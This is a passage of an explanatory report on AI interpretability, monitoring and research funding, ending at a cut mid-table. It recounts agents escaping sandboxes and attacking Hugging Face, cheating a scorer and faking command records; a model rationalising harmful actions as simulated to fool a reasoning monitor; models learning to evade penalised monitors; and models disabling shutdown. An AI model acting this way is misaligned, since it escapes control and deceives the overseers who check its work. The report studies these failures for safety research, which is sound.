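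The activations add a little evidence. At one point the model called a payment page simulated in its reasoning, while the description of its activations referred to a real page from the payment company Stripe. But the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would wrongly label a simulated system as real. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions also repeatedly mentioned building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so these descriptions may only have summarised the text. The company considers the evidence from activations inconclusive on its own and says that it weakly suggests a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state.

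A second, unreleased model in the inquiry spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was a replica. For most of that run, the activations showed no sign that the model had doubts it left out of its reasoning. This result is also useful, because a tool that found concealment everywhere would not help identify real cases of it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face inquiry

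In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face. At OpenAI's invitation, researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to work together on cheating in a security test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

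The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack or read its activations. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. It describes extensive reviews of written reasoning, actions and final outputs from past training and testing, but presents no analysis of the model's internals. Henry searched both reports and found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. OpenAI staff may have examined the model's activations before July's incident or during the inquiry, but the published findings don't rest on any such work.

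The inquiry found that the agents wrote openly about cheating and trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and they seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training, where it had unintentionally rewarded models for getting around restrictions. It reviewed the reasoning from those runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on.

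Transcripts also have weaknesses. At least 96 of those that METR examined, or about 7%, contained faked records of commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones. The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had been deceptive.

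Reading activations might not have changed the main conclusions here, because the agents' reasoning was so frank. It would have been more useful for a model like Mythos 5, whose reasoning repeatedly gave innocent explanations for harmful actions. Nobody could run the main model again, which was probably a greater loss, since Anthropic learned the most about its own case from replays. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

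### Developers as their own examiners

Anthropic had better access to its own models than METR had to OpenAI's, but it was investigating itself. Most of the other findings in this section have the same limitation. Anthropic built the models and the tools, chose the tests, and often used other Claude models to grade the results. It has published findings that reflect badly on it, including its retraction of the July account, but outsiders can't check the 26% and 19% figures because they don't have the models' activations.

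Outside researchers can check the method more easily than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for several models whose weights are public, and they report that another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a very similar method. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

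### Monitors in everyday use

A monitor has to judge a model while it works or soon afterwards, so it can't depend on weeks of replays. Most monitors for which developers have published results read text and actions. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that the system wasn't running on those tests. Detection alone might not have been enough, because on 27 June another tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same kind of test, and they decided they didn't need to stop it.

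Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

A monitor that reads activations could help with this kind of failure because it doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of serious incidents and an activation monitor misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 10%. If the activation monitor catches only incidents that the text monitor also catches, adding it doesn't help. So a fairly poor internal monitor can be worth having if it fails for different reasons than the text monitor does.

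The computation required limits how widely a company can use the more readable tools. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing the activation at every token of a one-million-token transcript would take 300 million tokens and cover only one layer of the network. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. Probes need little enough computation to run on everything, so a company could use them to pick out suspicious passages and then generate descriptions of those alone.

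If developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour, as Google's did when the penalty extended to its written reasoning. Bailey and colleagues defeated a probe, which suggests that monitoring activations does not reliably prevent this. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses during training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

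By December 2026, Anthropic was using production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey writes in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

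## Who pays for interpretability research

AI companies probably now pay for most of the research that would make internal monitors more reliable, since they own the frontier models and built most of the tools in the previous section. The US government has called for more interpretability research and set up a programme, AI Forge, to pay universities for some of it. The programme had no active projects in late August 2026.

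### One heading out of thirty

One of the 30 headings in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) concerns investment in interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping an AI system within limits that people have set, and robustness means withstanding deliberate attacks. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) quotes the plan's statement that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".

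Under the plan, DARPA, the US military's research agency, would lead a programme on all three subjects. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) welcomed the attention to interpretability. But they warned that the plan would "remain aspirational" without funding, staff and clear timelines, and pointed to deep cuts in budgets and personnel across the government.

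The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence of progress was material such as guidance, requests for information and programme announcements, and there was much less evidence that agencies and their partners had put funding to use. AI Forge has followed the same pattern so far.

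### What AI Forge would fund

AI Forge's research agenda came out of a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems to solve. The resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists 15 research challenges, five for each subject. In simplified form, the five for interpretability are:

1. Find the internal causes of a model's decisions, so that operators can predict how it will behave under stress.
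2. Trace failures that develop over a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
3. Automate the writing of explanations, and keep checking that they are true.
4. Explain why an AI agent took a particular sequence of actions.
5. Evaluate scientific results from AI systems that outperform human experts.

The first is close to Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a network. The third addresses the false statements that natural language autoencoders produce. But the second is a form of outside testing, and the fifth is mostly about checking a system's results.

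By late November, the list had changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the programme's website, showed nine challenges for a second cycle. Only two come under interpretability, and the one about scientific results has moved to a new category called AI assurance. A total for interpretability funding based on official categories would therefore change even if the same researchers kept doing the same work.

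### Who can apply, and for how much

On 1 June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked US universities to describe what they could contribute. DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, DARPA capped each project's budget at $1.5 million for the first cycle, including labour and overheads. Computing doesn't count towards the cap, and the programme offers access to frontier models and cloud computers separately. This access matters because universities can rarely afford to run experiments on a frontier model, even if a company allows it.

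Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on it. Foreign researchers without permanent residency can take part if the government approves them. Companies can join as partners or subcontractors, but national laboratories can't take part.

Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose between them, so some good interpretability proposals may never reach DARPA. But the rule spreads the opportunity across more universities and greatly reduces the reviewers' workload.

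In late August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first cycle has since closed, and no award appears to have become public. Applicants have to get through an initial review, a pitch day and contract negotiations before they receive any money, so the lack of public awards doesn't mean DARPA turned everybody down. The timetable seems to have slipped, though. In late November the website still said the next schedule would appear on 23 October.

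### Three proposals from 2025

A month before the action plan, the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* made a broader case for federal support, with three recommendations.

The first is to fund basic research. The White House would name interpretability a strategic priority in its national research plan, agencies would write their budget requests to match, and Congress would decide how much to provide. Besides ordinary grants, the memo suggests prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Such a promise costs little if nobody succeeds. But the government has to define success in advance, which is difficult when researchers still disagree about what counts as understanding a model.

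The second is for agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. Government experts would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes work to find weaknesses, and researchers would then use interpretability tools to find the causes and repair them. AI Forge also brings government, companies and researchers together, but it funds university-led projects, so an independent interpretability organisation would have to join as a partner.

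The third is to use government purchasing. When agencies buy AI for high-stakes uses, they would prefer systems that people can understand better, and would count poor understanding as part of a system's cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency has two bids for a system to screen visa applications. The opaque system costs $10 million, and one whose reasons staff can follow costs $11.5 million. If the agency expects hidden faults to cost it $2 million more with the opaque system, the other system is cheaper overall by $500,000. If it expects them to cost only $1 million more, the opaque system is cheaper by the same amount. The choice depends on the extra cost of hidden faults, which nobody yet knows how to estimate.

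The Federation accepts that ranking systems by interpretability is currently hard and suggests that the government's standards agency start developing ways to measure it. A poor measure could be worse than none, because if agencies gave extra points for explanations, a supplier could add a program that writes convincing ones whether or not they matched what the model did. DARPA's report also warns of this risk.

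The federal government already uses its purchases to influence how developers build AI. The action plan directs agencies to buy models only from developers who ensure that their systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". Stephenson and colleagues object that this term has no standard definition, so agencies could misuse the rule or apply it badly. A preference for interpretable AI would have the same problem without an agreed test. Agencies would also need to learn from what they buy. The Wilson Center cites a finding by the government's auditors that four agencies, including the one that runs federal purchasing, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

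Even so, purchasing may be the most promising of the three ideas for tasks where a readable model would work, such as scoring or sorting applications. An agency can ask every bidder to report how a readable model performed on the same data, much as Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions. This doesn't require a general ranking, but it doesn't work for chatbots.

### Setting the sums side by side

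The table compares some larger federal commitments with AI Forge's $1.5 million cap. The military figure comes from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, and the figure for DARPA's earlier AI campaign from DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

| Commitment | Amount | AI Forge projects it would pay for, at $1.5 million each |
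|---|---|---|
| NSF's share of a national network of programmable laboratories | $380 million | About 250 |
| DARPA's AI Next campaign, from 2018 | More than $2 billion | More than 1,300 |
| Request for the US military's own AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion | 2,800 |

DARPA has said only that it expects to make "several" awards a year. Ten awards at the cap would total $15 million, and the military's infrastructure request is 280 times that amount. If a third of the $15 million went to interpretability, the request would be 840 times the interpretability funding.

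The number of projects is also lopsided. The Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, selected 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

These ratios show only that the sums differ enormously. The $4.2 billion is a request, which Congress can cut, while AI Next's $2 billion covers several years. The AI Forge figure leaves out computing, which could be a large part of the real cost. Not all of DARPA's earlier spending counts as capability spending, because its AI programmes included work on explanation and assurance. The military's new computers could also run interpretability experiments.

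### What the companies spend

None of these sums includes what companies spend on their own interpretability research, which is probably the largest part of the total. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and OpenAI's weight-sparse models came out of such research. The Federation says in its memo that the government may need a clearer idea of which frontier developers do enough interpretability research. It adds that making companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release might not be enough to rank them.

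A published budget would be of limited help, because the same work can fit several budget categories. When Anthropic's researchers traced the cause of Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language, they were both testing an interpretability tool and fixing a product. An accountant could reasonably put their salaries under research, safety or ordinary development. Counting staff has a similar problem, because ten people who can train large experimental models may use far more resources than thirty who study small public ones.

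Capability spending is just as hard to define. A company uses its data centres to train new models but also to answer customers' questions, which is closer to production than to research. Dividing the salaries of an interpretability team by the full cost of those data centres would give a tiny percentage that is a poor measure of the company's research priorities. A fairer comparison would include only research staff and experimental computing on both sides, and would count projects that serve both aims, such as better training methods, as shared.

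### Is it too little?

DARPA argues for public money on the grounds that private industry underfunds the problems on its list because they have no immediate commercial payoff. NSF gave the same reason when it announced the programme. This is plausible, but both agencies are talking about national security needs, such as meeting military certification standards and working with old equipment. It is normal for the armed forces to pay for things that mainly they want, and the lack of a commercial supply doesn't show that companies spend too little on understanding their own chatbots.

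The people who call for more funding tend to work in the field or run its programmes. The Federation's memo, for example, thanks Lee Sharkey and other interpretability researchers for their ideas. These advocates know the work best and may well be right, but their support is weak evidence of a funding shortage.

Understanding its models helps a company reduce faults and perhaps improve training. The Federation argues that better understanding would also persuade cautious organisations to adopt AI in high-stakes work. If so, developers already have a commercial reason to pay for interpretability, which weakens the case for a subsidy.

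A better argument for public funding is that a company can't keep all the gains from its research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, so Anthropic's competitors can use a method Anthropic paid to develop. A company also has little reason to consider the harm its model's faults cause other people. And it gains almost nothing from research that would let outsiders compare its models with a rival's, especially if its own might look worse.

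AI Forge is fairly well designed for the first of these problems, because DARPA wants projects to release their results under licences that let anyone use them. But companies benefit from free results too, and DARPA tells them on its *AI Forge* page that taking part will let them draw on the country's best university talent. If a developer would have paid for a project anyway, public funding only saves it money. The funding would do more good on work that no single company has much reason to pay for, such as measuring how many planted faults each method misses across several companies' models.

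Whether a company spends too little on interpretability depends on how much the next dollar would achieve, so a low share of spending alone doesn't prove underspending. For example, imagine a company that spends $100 million on capability and $1 million on interpretability. Suppose another $1 million would produce benefits to society worth $2 million if spent on capability and $3 million if spent on interpretability. The company should then spend more on interpretability. But if there are no good researchers left to hire, the extra $1 million might produce only $500,000 in benefits, and the same 1% share would already be enough.

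Interpretability may also need less money to be useful. Probes, for example, are cheap to run. But a developer could spend a great deal on taking weight-sparse models much further.

The response to AI Forge is the best sign that more money could be put to use. Nearly 130 universities replied to a programme that expected to make several awards a year, which suggests that researchers are easier to find than funding. But the replies were non-binding, were limited to eight pages, and covered control and robustness as well as interpretability. A more useful figure would be the number of interpretability proposals that reviewers judged good enough to fund but had to reject for lack of money. DARPA will have that figure after each cycle and could publish it without naming the applicants.

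## Whether interpretability should come before greater capability

Extra money for interpretability would help much less if very powerful models arrived before researchers could use it. Some people therefore want developers to hold back capability until someone can reliably examine a model's internals. Others expect stronger models to make the research easier, or would put different safety work first. Some also worry that interpretability research itself speeds up capability.

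### A five-year job and a two-year lead

In April 2025, Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* made the best-known case for putting interpretability first. Training can give a model habits that nobody designed, so its developers can't rule out harmful ones. Deception is especially hard to test for without looking inside the model, and Amodei compared such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He expected AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, and thought it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

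His remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again. They would avoid training the model directly on the scan's results, because that would make the scan a less reliable test.

Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. But he thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China. Those countries could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

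Counting from 2025, the scan would be ready between 2030 and 2035. The table assumes that the democracies spend their whole lead on waiting.

| Scan ready | Powerful AI possible | Gap | Share of the gap that a 1–2 year lead closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2027 | 3 years | 33–67% |
| 2030 | 2026 | 4 years | 25–50% |
| 2035 | 2027 | 8 years | 13–25% |
| 2035 | 2026 | 9 years | 11–22% |

Even in the best case, the scan would be ready a year too late. If the democracies used only half their lead, they would close between 6% and 33% of the gap.

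This is a little unfair to Amodei, because "within 5–10 years" allows for earlier success. With powerful AI in 2027 and a two-year wait, the scan would have to be ready by 2029, four years after the essay. He also didn't see the race as all-or-nothing. A scan that finds 40% of serious faults is better than one that finds 20%, so waiting could be worthwhile even if the full scan came too late. But a developer would then release a very powerful model after only a partial check, which is close to what Amodei wanted to avoid.

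He also wrote in a footnote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries would slow down, given how much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make slowing down barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The published inquiries into the Hugging Face attack relied on transcripts and actions, so the evidence that persuaded him did not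 come from interpretability.

Amodei now thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. This claim is more modest than the one in his 2025 essay because it doesn't require a finished scan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation that would include audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

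A policy of waiting for interpretability also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. A regulator would have to decide how many hidden faults a scan may miss, then find out how many it does miss. Without such a rule, a company could declare the scan good enough whenever it wanted to release a model, or a cautious regulator could delay releases indefinitely. Amodei's newer proposals partly avoid this problem because outside evaluators don't need a reliable scan to check whether a company has kept its safety commitments.

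### Anthropic's 2027 goal

The 2025 essay also gave Anthropic a nearer target, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This target is narrower than the MRI because a detector can flag a problem without identifying its cause. A detector might also work on 2027's models but fail on much more advanced ones.

As of December 2026, "by 2027" could mean by the start of 2027, within a month, or by the end of it, within thirteen. The earlier deadline looks out of reach. The company doesn't yet consider its internal monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and in its audit of a model with a planted flaw, even the better-equipped auditors failed more than 85% of the time. But that audit tested only one flaw in one model. The tools also improved a lot during 2026, so success by the end of 2027 is still possible.

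It would be hard to prove that interpretability tools find most of a model's problems, because nobody knows how many they have missed. A fairer test than any published so far would be to plant 100 varied faults across several models and ask outside auditors to find more than half of them with few false alarms.

Even then, a model that passed could be unsafe. Suppose a model has ten serious problems and a tool has an 80% chance of detecting each one. The tool will find eight on average, but it has only about an 11% chance of finding all ten. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), "but failure to do so tells us little."

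### Stronger models to study, and to study with

Few people who write about interpretability would always put capability first, but several defend parts of the case for doing so. Amodei thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

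Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes a similar point about models' awareness of being tested. Researchers had predicted this awareness for years but saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Anthropic could not practise suppressing it until Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly showed it. The Google DeepMind team thinks it is usually best to postpone work on problems that today's models barely show.

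Delay could also mean that more people die of diseases AI might have cured. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. In 2025, he also expected that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, competition would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He still argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first.

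The argument that researchers need more capable models to study was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Models already cheat, conceal things and recognise tests, and Amodei calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, researchers have years of work to do on existing models. Some faults may appear only in stronger models, but that is a reason to build those models carefully rather than quickly, and to study them before release.

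A better reason to want stronger models is that they can do some of the research. Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and used AI to work out what they mean. A person spending one minute on each feature, without sleeping, would have needed 57 years. AI agents can now carry out whole audits, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed with the planted flaw.

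*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a more ambitious plan by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce would train one AI model on a large collection of experiments on another, then reward it for correctly answering questions whose answers researchers can verify. People could then ask it whether the other model has a hidden aim, or whether that model's written reasoning affected its answer. Steinhardt also wants the answers in a form that people have good reason to trust. This matters because a fluent but false answer could be worse than no answer.

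This case is weakest in its assumption that AI speeds up interpretability as much as capability, and the evidence for that is mixed. Interpretability tools have improved, but models have become harder to interpret in some ways. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

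Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These figures would help in deciding whether interpretability should come first, especially if companies reported them separately for interpretability and capability research.

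There is some reason to expect interpretability to lag. An AI agent that tries to make a model better at programming can run the model's programs and see whether they work. An agent that describes a model's activations may produce a convincing falsehood that nobody can check. If people have to do more of the checking, they will hold the work back:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share done by people + share done by AI ÷ *s*)

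Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does its share of the work 10 times as fast as people would, and that people still have to do 10% of capability work and 50% of interpretability work. Capability research would then go about 5.3 times as fast as before, and interpretability research only about 1.8 times as fast. Progress that used to take five years would take less than one year in capability research and almost three in interpretability research.

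With these numbers, AI assistance would make the timing problem worse even though it would greatly help both fields. The result would be different if researchers could automate the checking, which is one purpose of Steinhardt's verified questions.

### Two laboratories change course

Other critics doubt that anyone will fully understand neural networks, or that doing so would be enough. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They blamed a flawed assumption at the root of the field.

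Interpretability tools have helped Anthropic trace a fault in its training data and correct a misleading safety test, so "failed" is too strong. But explaining a model fully would be daunting. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features that Anthropic found might be 3% of the total. A complete list wouldn't be enough either, because features interact, and a billion features would form about 500 million billion pairs.

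Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) disputed nearly all of a long list of ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer. Segerie admitted overstating some claims to start a discussion, and later became more hopeful that the research was feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. The objection about priorities still applied, since a feasible method can be a poor use of scarce researchers.

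Nanda's doubts carry particular weight because he helped found the field. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". According to Henry, Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research, including the alternatives to interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding if it helps with the systems that come before superintelligence.

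Google DeepMind's team acted on these doubts. In December 2025 it announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to choosing safety problems on which it can measure progress. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving how closely they could rebuild an activation from a few features, which is a standard measure. In hindsight, it learned little from this because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error was good for.

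The team learned more from practical tests, which largely disproved its prediction that a detector built from sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from noticing that it was being tested, sparse autoencoders worked no better than a simple comparison of two prompts, despite years of work on them across the field. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

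The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled a file to prevent this, even when it had been asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion rather than an instinct for self-preservation, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

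Google DeepMind's researchers stopped there because the simple method had worked. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. The explanation for Gemini therefore doesn't cover every model, and Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't examine OpenAI's models to find out why.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months.

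| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| Earlier aim | Reverse-engineer networks completely | Understand networks' mechanisms fully |
| New aim | Safety problems with measurable progress | Monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehaviour |
| When the work should pay off | Within about 10 years, with extra weight on the next 2 to 5 | Now, or within 6 to 18 months |
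| Reasons | Disappointing progress and more realistic models to test on | Real incidents to investigate and worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less |

Neither change means giving up on studying models' internals in favour of other safety work. Google DeepMind found reading a model's reasoning surprisingly powerful, while Anthropic wants better internal monitors partly because it expects reading that reasoning to become less useful. The two announcements came a year apart, and the newer models are harder to read from outside, so Anthropic's reason is now the more pressing one.

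The changes weaken the case for waiting for a full explanation of a frontier model, since two of the leading teams no longer make that their main goal. They weaken the case for Amodei's MRI less. Doctors use scans without understanding every cell in the body, and Google DeepMind's researchers say their field's practical successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

### Does short-term work crowd out science?

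Some researchers think the laboratories are giving up too early. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, replied to Google DeepMind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), arguing that the field has made much progress towards simple explanations that accurately describe what a network does, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The weight-sparse models are evidence for both sides, because they are easier to understand than ordinary models but cost far more to run. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become cheap enough for frontier models.

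*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, describes how short-term aims could displace basic science. Interpretability work can reveal something about a model, or it can improve a practical result such as the number of deceptive answers a monitor catches. Practical improvements are easier to show, so a researcher who studies activations will often lose out to someone who just rewrites the prompt. In the shutdown experiment, for example, a careful study of Gemini's internals would have taken far longer and might have reached the same answer.

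The post also claims that natural language autoencoders may fail both standards, because they can describe thoughts a model never had and because nobody can trace a description to a specific part of an activation. This is too harsh, since Anthropic's experiment with odd and even numbers showed that at least some of what the tool describes is real.

A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected more broadly that choosing research by its expected effect steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Google DeepMind's team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it. It tells its own researchers to look for a practical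 test after about two weeks, though they can carry on if they see signs of progress. The team admits it can't easily tell how crowded the ambitious work is.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is still attempting something that practical tests may never provide. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of estimating how often a model will fail catastrophically from its structure, without having to see it fail even once. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests is

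1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If a model fails about once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing a failure. The developer would probably see none and release the model, and a billion uses would then produce about 1,000 failures. A method that worked out the failure rate from the model's structure could warn the developer before release. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model.

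The center would also train the model to lower the estimated risk, which conflicts with Amodei's advice not to train on the results of a scan. Lowering the estimate makes the model safer if the estimate is accurate, but otherwise training could replace the dangers it detects with ones it misses. Basic research would have to establish how accurate the estimate is before anyone could safely use it this way.

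How much the new priorities displace such work depends on who else will do it. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing power, whereas few people outside the companies can examine new frontier models. It therefore makes some sense for company teams to concentrate on those models. But then somebody else has to fund the slow research, and AI Forge doesn't look well suited to it because its projects last at most a year.

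### When understanding speeds up capability

Holding back capability while funding interpretability works only if the two are reasonably separate. The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts gives several examples where they were not in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*:

| Finding or method | What it helped to improve |
|---|---|
| A way of showing which parts of an image a network uses, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013) | An image classifier that beat its rivals |
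| Induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in the text and continue it | H3 and BASED, language models with an alternative to the usual transformer design |
| Register tokens, extra inputs that give an image model somewhere to store information | Transformers that process images |

Potts was defending interpretability research against people who think it has contributed little to progress in AI. For someone who wants capability to slow down, the same examples are a warning. They show that interpretability has advanced capability but not by how much, and none shows that it caused more than a small part of AI's recent progress.

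Companies see commercial value in interpretability. In his 2025 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations. He encouraged competitors to invest in it too if they didn't want this to happen. He gave mortgage lending as one example of a use that opacity currently blocks. Better explanations would let companies use AI there, which could increase the money available for building more capable models.

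The startup Goodfire markets itself on the same connection. Its *On optimism for interpretability* describes a move from "powerful-but-unreliable AI" to systems that people design intentionally, and expresses confidence that interpretability tools can arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying Goodfire or working with it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Such interest could bring interpretability much more money, but a buyer would also decide what to use interpretability for.

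In 2023, concerns like these led safety researchers to debate whether to publish interpretability results at all. Anyone can use a published finding, including people who only want a stronger model. But keeping a finding secret also withholds it from safety researchers at other companies and from outsiders who might find mistakes in it.

One way to judge a finding is by how publishing it would affect the gap between the arrival of powerful AI and that of a reliable scan. If publication brings the scan forward by six months and powerful AI by one month, the gap shrinks by five months. If it brings the scan forward by one month and powerful AI by two, the gap grows by one month. A tool that only detects faults is more likely to shrink the gap, while a finding about how to design better networks is more likely to widen it. A general rule for or against publishing would therefore get some cases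 wrong.

An interpretability team's intentions are a poor guide to the effect of its work, because a team that never tries to improve capability can still publish something that does. In an online exchange about Anthropic, one person wrote that the company's interpretability team didn't seem to be working specifically towards greater capability. Another replied that the team was probably under a lot of pressure to help with it, and both could be right.

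This overlap makes it harder to slow capability by moving researchers into interpretability, but it also gives companies a reason to pay for the research themselves. The overlap matters most for tools that improve training, where a finding that helps developers remove a dangerous behavior from a model may also help them remove an ordinary weakness.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Many of these disagreements are about facts, even if nobody can settle them yet.

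| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
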